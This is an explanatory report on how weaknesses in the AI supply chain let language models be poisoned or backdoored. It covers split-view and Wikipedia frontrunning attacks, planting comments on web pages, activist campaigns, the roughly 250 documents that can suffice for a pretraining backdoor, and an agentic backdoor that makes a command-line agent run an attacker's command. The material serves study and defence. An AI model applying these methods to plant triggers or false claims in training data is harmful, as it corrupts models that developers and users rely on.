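# How weaknesses in the AI supply chain let models be poisoned

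## What model poisoning is and what an AI supply chain consists of

Model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of an AI model so that it behaves harmfully. An attacker can poison a model by changing its training data or by changing the finished model. The risk grows with the amount of outside material that goes into a model, which is usually large. Developers scrape text from the public web, buy labels and written examples from vendors, reuse datasets that strangers assembled, and start from models that other organisations trained. The AI supply chain consists of the data, labels, models, software and services that a team takes from outside, and the organisations that supply them.

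Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, define the chain more narrowly. They count only the software that produces, transforms, stores and serves a system's parts, and treat datasets and trained models as things this software handles. Even by this definition the chain is long. They found 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code behind 48 open-source projects commonly used in production. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies of seven other countries, lists training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services as parts of the chain. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from an open community of software security specialists, also includes a firm's own departments, since they pass data and models to one another.

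The wide definition of the AI supply chain is the useful one for poisoning, because the harmful material is usually in data or in a trained model, which code review does not cover. An engineer can work out what a script does by reading it, but, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can infer a trained model's behaviour by inspecting the learned numbers that produce it.

### How a model learns

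A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. During training, a program feeds text to the model, measures the error in the model's prediction of the next word fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The model's behaviour comes from the examples in this text rather than from hand-written rules, so a person who controls some of the examples has some control over the behaviour.

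Training happens in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest, and uses mostly web text. Developers first curate this text by extracting it from web pages, filtering it and removing duplicates. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, illustrates the sequence with OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its developers pretrained it on a large quantity of low-quality internet text, trained it further on a small set of ideal answers, collected human comparisons between answers to build a scoring model, and then used reinforcement learning to push the assistant towards high scores. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The original developer does it during post-training, and customers do it again to fit the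 model to their own work. The model a team starts from is called its base model. Different organisations often carry out different stages, and each stage has its own suppliers.

### Data poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Data poisoning means deliberately altering or adding training data to change what a model learns. An attacker may alter the examples themselves or only their labels, the answers attached to them. Some attackers want to damage the model's performance in general, which OWASP calls sabotage. OWASP considers sabotage relatively easy to detect because the model makes mistakes on ordinary inputs, which ordinary tests include.

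A backdoor is harder to find because it is planted behaviour that appears only when a certain input, called the trigger, is present. The first published example, BadNets, dates from 2017. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the researchers added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed the labels of those images to one chosen class. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then assigned any image with the patch to it, whatever the image showed. In a language model, the trigger can be a word or phrase. Experimenters usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of test cases with the trigger in which the planted behaviour appears. They also report the model's ordinary accuracy, which a good backdoor leaves almost unchanged.

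Poisoning can be limited to one subject without depending on a secret trigger. For example, a model may have learned a false claim about one drug, or a preference for one manufacturer, which it will express to anyone who raises the subject. Vassilev and colleagues therefore distinguish targeted poisoning from backdoor poisoning, while OWASP treats the two names as synonyms. The distinction matters for testing because a tester who knows the subject may come across a false claim about a drug by asking about it, but is unlikely to guess a trigger phrase.

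### Rival meanings of "model poisoning"

Writers agree fairly well on what data poisoning means, but less so on model poisoning. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, whose text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires measures against attacks on high-risk systems. It uses "data poisoning" for attacks on the training dataset and "model poisoning" for attacks on "pre-trained components used in training".

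Vassilev and colleagues instead distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning by what the attacker can do. In their glossary, data poisoning requires control over part of the training data, and model poisoning uses "model control", the ability to change a model's parameters. Their chapters apply these definitions a little more loosely. One describes direct modification of a trained model, mostly in federated learning, where many participants send updates to a shared model and a dishonest participant can send a harmful one. Another describes suppliers who offer maliciously designed pretrained models for others to build on.

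A third group uses the term for the result, whatever method the attacker used. MITRE's *Poison AI Model*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers direct changes to weights, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning. OWASP uses "broad model poisoning" to cover poisoned data, tampering inside the development environment, and manipulation of a supplied model. Its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications puts data and model poisoning under one heading, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition keeps them together and has a separate entry for supply chain risks.

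One case shows how far the definitions diverge. Somebody plants false pages on the web, a developer unknowingly pretrains a model on them, and a customer downloads the model and fine-tunes it. Under NIST's glossary, this is only data poisoning, because the person who planted the pages never controlled a model. Under the Act's wording, the developer has a poisoned training set and the customer has a poisoned pre-trained component. In MITRE's sense, the model is simply poisoned. OWASP's descriptions of data poisoning and supply-chain model poisoning both cover the case. A customer whose contract requires a vendor to prevent "model poisoning" without defining it could find after an incident that the vendor understood the term differently.

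From here on, "model poisoning" is used broadly to mean deliberately introducing harmful behaviour into a model through its training data or its weights. Data poisoning is one form of it.

### Four things that poisoning is not

Prompt injection is the attack people most often confuse with poisoning. The attacker adds instructions to the text a model receives while in use, and the model follows them in place of its operator's instructions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes injection as changing the user's query x to x ⊕ δ, where δ is the added instruction, while leaving the parameters θ unchanged. Poisoning leaves the query unchanged and shifts the parameters by Δθ = θ′ − θ(clean), the difference between the weights after poisoned training and the weights that clean training would have produced. Injection leaves no change in the model once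 the injected text is gone, whereas the shift in the weights remains for every user until somebody retrains or replaces the model.

False pages that a model reads during a live search are closely related to injection. Many assistants look up documents when they answer, and whoever controls those documents can distort the answer. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability resource control and list it separately from control of training data. Cesarano and Monperrus draw the same distinction between a training dataset, which shapes the parameters and then stays fixed, and a store of lookup documents, which can change daily without anyone touching the model. OWASP counts manipulated lookup documents as data poisoning too, because they also steer behaviour. The narrower definition, which excludes them, is better for tracing causes, since deleting a live page fixes a false answer that comes from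 that page but not one that comes from the weights. The same page can cause both problems, however, because a crawler may collect it for the next training run, and some operators record their system's conversations, including retrieved pages, and train on them later.

Malicious code in a model file attacks the computer that opens the file. Some file formats for storing models can hold executable code, which runs when an engineer loads the model. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, researchers disclosed in February 2024 that roughly a hundred models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, contained such malicious code. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* lists embedded malware and poisoned weights as different kinds of manipulation. They also need different remedies, because a storage format that cannot hold executable code prevents the malware attack but can still store poisoned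 weights.

Poisoning can also be confused with bad data that nobody planted. Training sets contain outdated advice, mistaken labels and lopsided samples, and a model learns these as readily as it learns planted material. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes low-quality data as "not an intentional attack", and Vassilev and colleagues leave flaws without an adversary out of their taxonomy. The difference is intent, which can't be seen in the model's weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and co-workers that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. An investigator who finds that a model behaves oddly on one kind of input therefore needs evidence from outside the model to establish whether anyone caused this deliberately.

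### A hospital group builds an assistant

The running example is an imaginary hospital group that wants an assistant to answer its staff's questions about procedures, medicines and paperwork. The group cannot afford to pretrain a model, so it downloads a base model and fine-tunes it on a public medical dataset, question-and-answer pairs bought from a vendor, and examples written by a larger model that it rents from an AI company. The stakes are higher in medicine, and *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) identifies biomedical language models as an application where experts in the field need to check the data.

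| Part | Who can alter it before the hospital trains on it |
|---|---|
| Downloaded base model | The developer and its staff; people whose web text the developer scraped; the developer's own data vendors; anyone who fine-tunes, converts or re-uploads a copy; anyone who takes over the account that hosts it |
| Public dataset | The original contributors; the maintainers; the makers of any earlier dataset from which it derives; the owners of linked web addresses, if the dataset is a list of links |
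| Bought question-and-answer pairs | The vendor's writers and reviewers; subcontractors; the suppliers of any AI tools those writers use; anyone who breaks into the vendor's storage |
| Examples from the larger model | The company that runs the larger model (the teacher model) and can change it without notice; anyone who poisoned the teacher; whoever writes the prompts |

Hospital engineers, and any intruder with their access, can alter all four once the files arrive. The hospital has no contract with most of the people in the table and does not know their names. Real supply chains are at least as complicated. OWASP gives the example of a model built on a vendor's base model and fine-tuned on data from one source. The base model's own training data reportedly came from two more sources, one of which had labels from yet another vendor.

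### Weakness and attack

The table lists only opportunities for attack. A weakness is a property of the chain that would let a harmful change in or let it go unnoticed, and an attack is someone's deliberate use of a weakness. The hospital has a weakness if it downloads its public dataset without an integrity check, which tests whether a file has changed since a given moment. If somebody then swaps the file, the hospital suffers an attack. The weakness exists even if nobody does this, and it could also let in a copy that was accidentally corrupted or out of date.

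When researchers poison their own model in a laboratory, they show that a weakness exists and how much effort it takes to exploit, but not that anyone is exploiting it. Attacks are far less well documented than weaknesses, and some of that gap may come from backdoor attacks that nobody has found. Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because it requires control over training. The cases they document are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within 24 hours in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored ransomware samples submitted to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them. The hospital's assistant would resemble them only if the hospital trained it on its users' conversations. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites reporting that adversaries are already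 poisoning AI training data, but it names no case.

### Five conditions for success

A weakness at one point is rarely enough for an attacker, because planted material has a long way to travel. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, write the first part of the journey as a chain of probabilities:

P(included) = P(attacker can place text on the page) × P(crawler captures the text) × P(filters keep it)

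Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The chain ends once the text is in the training set, but a harmful effect on users requires further conditions, which bring the total to five.

1. The material gets in. It reaches the pool of data, or the model file, from which a team builds.
2. It survives curation. *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a 2026 paper, shows why this is a separate hurdle. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) deals with tools that site owners use against AI crawlers, among them Nepenthes, which leads a crawler into a maze of generated pages. Two web crawls had captured 36 pages of one such maze. In the part of FineWeb, a public pretraining dataset, that derives from those crawls, a search of more than 443 million documents turned up one.
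3. There is enough of it to change what the model learns. For a backdoor planted in pretraining, Graf and colleagues take about 250 documents as their working figure, from an experiment by Souly and colleagues (2025).
4. Its effect outlasts later training. Every stage after the poisoned one adjusts the same weights again and may weaken what the attacker planted.
5. It goes unnoticed, in the data, in tests and in daily use, for long enough to do its harm.

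An attacker needs all five conditions, so a defender who reliably breaks any one of them stops the attack. But where planting poisoned pages is easy, an attacker can make up for each page's low odds of success by planting many. The conditions also affect one another. More poison makes the third easier to meet but the second and fifth harder, since, as Vassilev and colleagues note, methods for cleaning training data work better when the poison is a relatively large share of it. If a small amount suffices, the attacker largely avoids that trade-off, which is why the third condition matters so much in the dispute over how serious the threat is.

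The conditions also apply differently to the hospital's four parts. Text planted on the web has to meet all of them before it reaches the hospital through a base model. Someone who uploads an already poisoned model skips most of them because they chose the training data themselves. The hospital only has to download the file, and the backdoor then has to survive the hospital's fine-tuning and escape its tests. Bought question-and-answer pairs are used in the last stage of training, so little or no later training can weaken the poison, but there are few enough of them that a pharmacist could read a good share. The examples from the larger model add a condition, because the planted behaviour must appear in that model's ordinary answers, or leave some trace in them, before the hospital's model can learn it.

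## How planted text on public web pages reaches training data

A developer who pretrains a language model on web text can read only a tiny part of it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, says it is impractical for any single organisation to vet public datasets fully. Whether planted text reaches the training data therefore depends mostly on who can add text to web pages and what automatic filters remove.

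In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider could get altered material into a dataset that real developers use. Research on poisoning had long skipped this question, with experimenters altering a training set themselves and measuring the effect on the model. The paper describes two weaknesses, both of which arise because a web page can differ between the time somebody checks it and the time somebody copies it.

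### Datasets that are lists of links

Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, rather than the images themselves, because storing the images would cost too much or raise copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images from those addresses, perhaps years after the maintainer compiled the list. The user may then find something different at an address from what the maintainer saw, a weakness that Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning.

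The simplest way for the content to change is through an expired domain name. Owners lease domain names for short periods, and when an owner stops paying, anyone can take over the name and put new images at the old addresses. The new owner can't change the captions, which are fixed in the list.

The researchers examined ten datasets in 2022 and found that the share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, a list of 2.3 billion links from that year, to 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity photographs. Older lists are easier to poison, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, so on the day it was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could have bought for under $1,000. At July 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of any of the ten datasets, or about 40,000 images in the case of LAION-400M, cost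 no more than $60 a year.

To check whether people still download the datasets, and so whether buying expired domains would let an attacker poison them, the researchers bought six such domains for each dataset, served no images from them, and logged the requests. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's listed addresses on those domains. Even with this strict rule, they counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

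They also simulated an attack by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of LAION-400M. A model trained on this copy gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label in 60% of trials. A second test, which tried to make an image safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

Nobody seems to have exploited the weakness in the two datasets the researchers checked. They searched for domains whose owner and images had both changed since each dataset's release. The only match belonged to a domain speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every image request.

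### Edits that are live when a site is copied

The other weakness affects sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia is the most important of these for training data. It forbids crawlers to scrape its live pages and instead publishes complete copies, called snapshots, twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures a bad edit before they undo it, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this attack frontrunning, because the attacker edits the page just before the snapshot.

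Frontrunning works only if the attacker can predict when an article will be copied. The English snapshot took nearly a day and went through the articles in a regular order, so the researchers could predict each article's copy time to within about an hour. An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, but editing too early gives editors time to undo the change. Roughly 32% of the reversions the researchers studied came more than an hour after the edit. Allowing for both risks, they estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot.

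The 6.5% estimate is based on Wikipedia's public edit history, and the researchers made no edits themselves. A real attacker would run into bans and rate limits on editing, and so could not poison close to that share of the encyclopedia. But the estimate assumes only one attempt per article, and an attacker targeting a few articles could keep trying. Smaller Wikipedias are often more exposed. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with a median of 8.2% and a maximum of 25.3%. Models for these languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia because less other text is available.

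### What has changed since 2023

After the warning, the maintainers of six of the ten link datasets responded by publishing hashes, which let a downloader discard any image that has changed. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the download tool that had made about three quarters of the requests they logged. But three datasets released after the first version of their paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

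"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" proposed that Wikipedia copy its articles in random order, or hold back each snapshot and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it. The paper estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

Neither remedy works for the open web, which supplies most of the text for language models. Developers usually take this text from Common Crawl, a public archive of regularly crawled web pages. It has no trusted first version to compare a page against and no editors to undo bad changes. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open pretraining dataset. The 2023 work therefore left open whether an outsider could plant text across the many ordinary sites that make up nearly all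 of such a dataset.

### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues studied that question in comment sections, where strangers can add text to pages they do not own. They assume an attacker who has no access to the developer's systems and does not know which pages a crawler will collect. Their method, HALFLIFE, estimates the probability that a comment aimed at a random page ends up in training data. It does this by estimating the chain of probabilities given earlier: that the page accepts comments, that the comment survives text extraction, and that the page survives filtering.

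For the first factor, they searched the code of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 crawl for signs of comment software and found comments on 3.4% of the pages.

The second factor is extraction, in which a program pulls the main text out of a page's code and discards menus and other clutter. Posting on real sites could have harmed their users, so the researchers used saved copies. They replaced the existing comments with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the extraction tool used for Dolma 3. The tool kept the planted text in 71.9% of cases.

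For the third factor, they ran the extracted pages through Dolma 3's filters. The first filter removes pages that are on blocklists, have an unsuitable length, or contain too many symbols or too much repetition. The second removes pages that do not appear to be in English. The third uses a trained classifier to score each page's quality and removes those below a threshold for their topic. The filters passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of the pages that reached them, respectively, so 5.5% of the extracted pages passed all three. A check for duplicate documents removed nothing more.

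| Step | Share that passes | Left from 1,000,000 attempted pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

The whole calculation is:

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

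The largest loss comes at the first step, because most pages have no comments. After that, planted comments do almost as well as genuine ones. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, against 5.5% for pages with planted ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant. They also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which earlier versions had survived, but this did not significantly improve the comments' chances of passing. Both results suggest that whether a comment survives depends mainly on the page around it. The filters score whole documents, so a short false comment under a well-written article benefits from the article's quality.

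Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia supplies. This compares only scale, and it assumes that someone comments on every page that has comments. It also compares a share of pages before filtering with a share of documents after filtering.

The researchers found that text from advertisements placed by advertising networks does not reach the dataset, even though anyone can pay a network to place material on thousands of sites. Among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders, which a browser fills only when somebody opens the page, and none contained a text advertisement. The researchers then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser so that the slots would fill. About three quarters of the advertisements appeared in sealed frames whose content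 does not become part of the page's own text. A further 5.6% of the slots put text on the page, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray program code, not text written by advertisers. The test covered only advertisements that networks place automatically, not sponsored articles, which a site's owner publishes as part of the page.

### How many pages an attacker would need

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the training set has to try about n/p pages. At a probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get in 250 documents, the number from Souly and colleagues' experiment (covered in Fortune by Nolan, 2025).

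Most of these pages have no comments, so the attacker would visit them and leave without posting. Only about 6,300 planted comments would have to appear, because 250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055) ≈ 6,300. Automated posting, which spammers have used for decades, could easily produce that many. The estimate rests on several assumptions, though, most of which favour the attacker.

A page that displays comments may not accept them from everyone. In a separate sample of 372,883 pages with comment software, Graf and colleagues found that 84,429 (23%) accepted posts from people without an account. If the same share holds generally, an attacker without accounts would still need only 6,300 comments but would have to search more than 800,000 pages to find places to post them.

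A bigger gap is that HALFLIFE has no factor for comments that spam filters and human moderators on real sites block or delete. The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, whose default settings let anyone comment. If one comment in ten stayed up until a crawler arrived, the attacker would have to post 63,000 comments. The calculation also leaves out the chance that no crawler returns to a page after the comment goes up, because the sample consists of pages that Common Crawl had already collected.

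The result also depends on which filters the pages have to pass. *Anti-AI in the Wild* ran unfiltered Common Crawl pages through its own reconstructions of three other public filtering pipelines. C4 kept 15.3% of the pages, FineWeb 8.7% and DCLM-baseline 0.2%. These rates cover all web pages, with or without comments, so they are only a rough substitute for HALFLIFE's third factor. If they are used that way, the attacker needs about 67,000 attempted pages against C4 and about five million against DCLM-baseline. Commercial developers' filters are not public.

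The comments were also much shorter than the documents in the backdoor experiment. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents averaged about 1,680 tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens. This difference may not matter if the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents. But if it depends on the total amount of poisoned text, the attacker needs about 8,400 comments in the final dataset rather than 250, and would therefore have to try to plant comments on more than six million pages.

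Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker chooses pages at random, but a careful attacker could do better. The makers of open datasets publish their sources and filtering tools, so an attacker could concentrate on pages likely to pass the filters. Graf and colleagues did not measure how much this would help. They expect attacks on less widely used languages to be easier, because a given number of comments makes up a larger share of the available text.

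Together, the corrections could easily raise the figure of 190,000 tenfold or more, so it is better evidence that the route exists than of what it costs. An increase that large would probably rule out a lone hobbyist, but not an organisation that already runs spam or propaganda networks.

Developers could prevent much of this themselves. Graf and colleagues suggest stripping comments before extraction or filtering them separately from the article they appear under. Stripping comments would bring the second factor close to zero, but it would also remove genuine discussion, some of which is useful training text.

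### What rewriting removes and what it preserves

Some developers now also curate web pages by having a language model rephrase them as cleaner prose before training. This is meant to improve quality, but it also changes any poison on the page. Graf and colleagues tested this by planting four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed every filter, with 257 to 310 pages for each kind. They then had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

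| Planted material | What the researchers looked for afterwards | Share of pages where it survived |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger followed by gibberish | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the preceding instructions | The word-for-word repeat | 1.0% |
| A trigger followed by a harmful answer | The trigger | 6.7% |
| The same | The content of the harmful answer | 70.0% |
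| A claim that one company is better than its rival | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes wording but keeps meaning, so it is much more effective against backdoors than against false claims. The usual kind of backdoor needs its trigger to appear in the training text, and a rewriting model tends to drop or alter an odd string of characters. With survival rates between 1.0% and 6.7%, an attacker would need at least fifteen times as many pages to get the same number of intact examples into the data. The estimate of 190,000 pages is for a backdoor, so it does not apply to a developer who rewrites all of its web text.

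Planted claims, by contrast, can survive rewriting. Suppose somebody plants comments on health blogs saying that a certain drug is safe at twice its real maximum dose, and the developer of the hospital group's base model collects those pages. The rewriting model has no instruction to check facts. If the drug claim survives as often as the product claims did in the experiment, about two thirds of the pages will still contain it, probably in better English. Planted claims can also affect what a model learns. When Graf and colleagues trained small models on data containing comments of this type, the models' brand preferences shifted.

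Most of the harmful answers survived the rewriting without their triggers. A model trained on the rewritten pages would process these answers as ordinary text, so it might learn something harmful from them but not a backdoor.

### Public campaigns to corrupt training data

Researchers have kept their poison in saved copies and test sites, but some opponents of AI are openly trying to get theirs into real models. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (August 2026) says they aim to feed future systems enough false or corrupted material to make them less useful. One centre of this activity is the Reddit group r/poisonai. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which calls it r/poison, reported that it had 46,000 followers only months after it was created in January.

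The group's best-known success came in June 2026, when AI summaries on the search engine DuckDuckGo falsely stated that Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President J.D. Vance, who had supposedly died of it too. Dellinger (2026) explains in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that Vance's death from rabies was a running hoax on r/poisonai. Dellinger attributes the error partly to the campaign and partly to the AI's poor handling of several sources at once.

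DuckDuckGo's AI tools run on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, and one of these most likely retrieved the hoax during a live search, which would not be training-data poisoning. Live search also explains a stunt described in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*, despite the title. A writer published an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, and leading chatbots were repeating it less than 24 hours later. That is too soon for training to be the cause, because no developer collects a page, trains a model on it and releases the model within a day.

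Poison Fountain does aim at training, with a service that produces text and code containing deliberate errors. Website owners who join the campaign serve this material to AI crawlers in place of their own pages. Futurism reported the launch and cited a source who claimed to the technology site The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, researchers collected 2,000 of the service's responses and checked 322 by hand. Of those checked, 68% contained at least one invented fact, misused function or piece of broken logic.

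Some material of this kind has reached Common Crawl. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, the researchers found 564 distinct documents from three activist sites. Nepenthes, the maze of generated pages mentioned earlier, accounted for 495, a blogger's home-made maze for 55, and Poison Fountain for 14. Each site belonged to the person who had built the tool. The crawls contained nothing from the one independent site the researchers knew was serving Poison Fountain's output. The researchers found another 4,353 generated pages from two sites belonging to the developer of Iocaine, a similar maze tool.

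The mazes exist mainly to waste crawlers' time, and little of their text reads like real writing. Between 0% and 6.7% of the pages that the researchers generated with Nepenthes and Iocaine survived the three text pipelines. Poison Fountain's text survived more often in two of them, with 13.0% passing FineWeb and 50.8% passing C4, but only 0.1% passed DCLM-baseline. The filters removed the rest because it was formatted like technical documentation. FineWeb kept even less genuine technical documentation, only 0.3%.

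Filtering made almost no difference for program code. StarCoder2, a public pipeline for code, kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's files and 95.0% of ordinary files from the code-sharing site GitHub. Errors were about as common among the files it kept (65.2%) as among all the files (66.5%). StarCoder2 takes its data from code repositories rather than web pages, so the faulty code reaches it only if somebody uploads that code to a repository. At least one activist tool does this automatically.

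The researchers also ran three sets of poisoned examples from published attacks through the filters, along with clean versions of the same examples. The survival rates differed by at most 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned version survived more often. These pipelines check whether a document is well formed, not whether it is true, so developers can't treat data that passes them as verified.

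This does not show that Poison Fountain is damaging models, because the researchers did not train a model on its output and measure the effect. Fourteen documents is a very small number, and the service's errors are scattered over many subjects. The 250 documents in the backdoor study all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, whereas random mistakes do not reinforce one another in this way and are more like the ordinary bad data already on the web. The campaign also seems to depend on few people. Of the 3,312 Reddit posts the researchers identified about action against AI, only 4.6% concerned data poisoning, and Poison Fountain's developer wrote more than half of the posts in the service's own group.

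The one Nepenthes page in FineWeb is the only campaign material the researchers found in a released training dataset. They could not have found Poison Fountain because the version they searched ends with crawls from June 2025, about six months before the service appeared. A public dataset built from the 2026 crawls would allow a proper check. Commercial developers do not disclose what their crawlers collect, so outsiders cannot search their training data in the same way.

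## How much poison a model needs and whether later training removes it

People who doubt that planted web text can harm a large model usually make one of two arguments. Researchers have tested the premises of both, and neither argument holds in general. The first is that dilution makes a few hundred bad documents harmless among billions of good ones. If so, planted text will rarely meet the third condition for a successful attack, that there is enough of it to change what the model learns. The second is that later training on clean data washes out whatever the bad documents taught the model. In that case, the text will fail the fourth condition, that its effect outlasts later training.

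### Does a huge dataset dilute the poison?

The dilution argument has three premises: larger models train on more data, an attacker can plant only a limited number of documents, and the effect of poison depends on its share of the training data. If all three are true, larger models are harder to poison.

The premise about data is broadly correct. A common rule of thumb, the Chinchilla rule, is to use about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model twice as large trains on twice as much text. The premise about the attacker is weaker, because a developer who collects more pages also collects from more places where someone may have planted poison. But the argument depends mostly on the premise about shares, which experimenters long took for granted. Zhang and co-workers (2024), for example, assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data, which would be 260 million tokens of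 poison for a model trained on 260 billion tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues tested the premise by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the model and its dataset grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, following the 20-token rule. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the prescribed amount of text, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the data, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

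The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger on 300 test prompts. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and they counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, models of every size ended training with increases above 200.

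The share of poison in the largest model follows from the average length of a poisoned document, 1,680 tokens:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens = 420,000 poisoned tokens

13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens under the 20-token rule | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
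| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The poisoned share of the training data fell about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the attack worked about equally well. The backdoor also appeared after each model had processed about the same number of poisoned documents, however much clean text came between them. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which may make up for the extra clean data.

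They found the same pattern with a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on data containing between 0.1% and 5% poison. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. However, the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. This may be because the model needs a minimum number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour.

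### Why 250 is not a universal number

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, describes the backdoors as simple and "designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Producing gibberish is probably among the easiest things to teach a model. The researchers tested the 72 models during and at the end of pretraining, without first training them as assistants, so the figure of 250 applies only to the third condition.

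Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried the harder task of getting an AI agent that works through a computer's command line to run an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. They also put each model through its full post-training before counting successes. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack never succeeded in models of 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 documents, the best result was success on 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each prompt.

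Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 poisoned documents in their main experiments, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. At the inclusion rate estimated earlier for web comments, an attacker would have to try to comment on nearly 400 million pages to get that many into the training data. The earlier figure of 190,000 pages is therefore much too low for this backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested most smaller doses only once, so their results don't show where between 2,500 and 500,000 documents the attack becomes reliable.

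### The same question in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets, so researchers can vary the amount of clean data more easily. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They repeated the language-switching attack on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

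If a writer at the hospital group's vendor planted 90 false question-and-answer pairs containing a trigger, buying 100,000 pairs instead of 1,000 would give the hospital little protection and make the planted pairs harder for a pharmacist to find.

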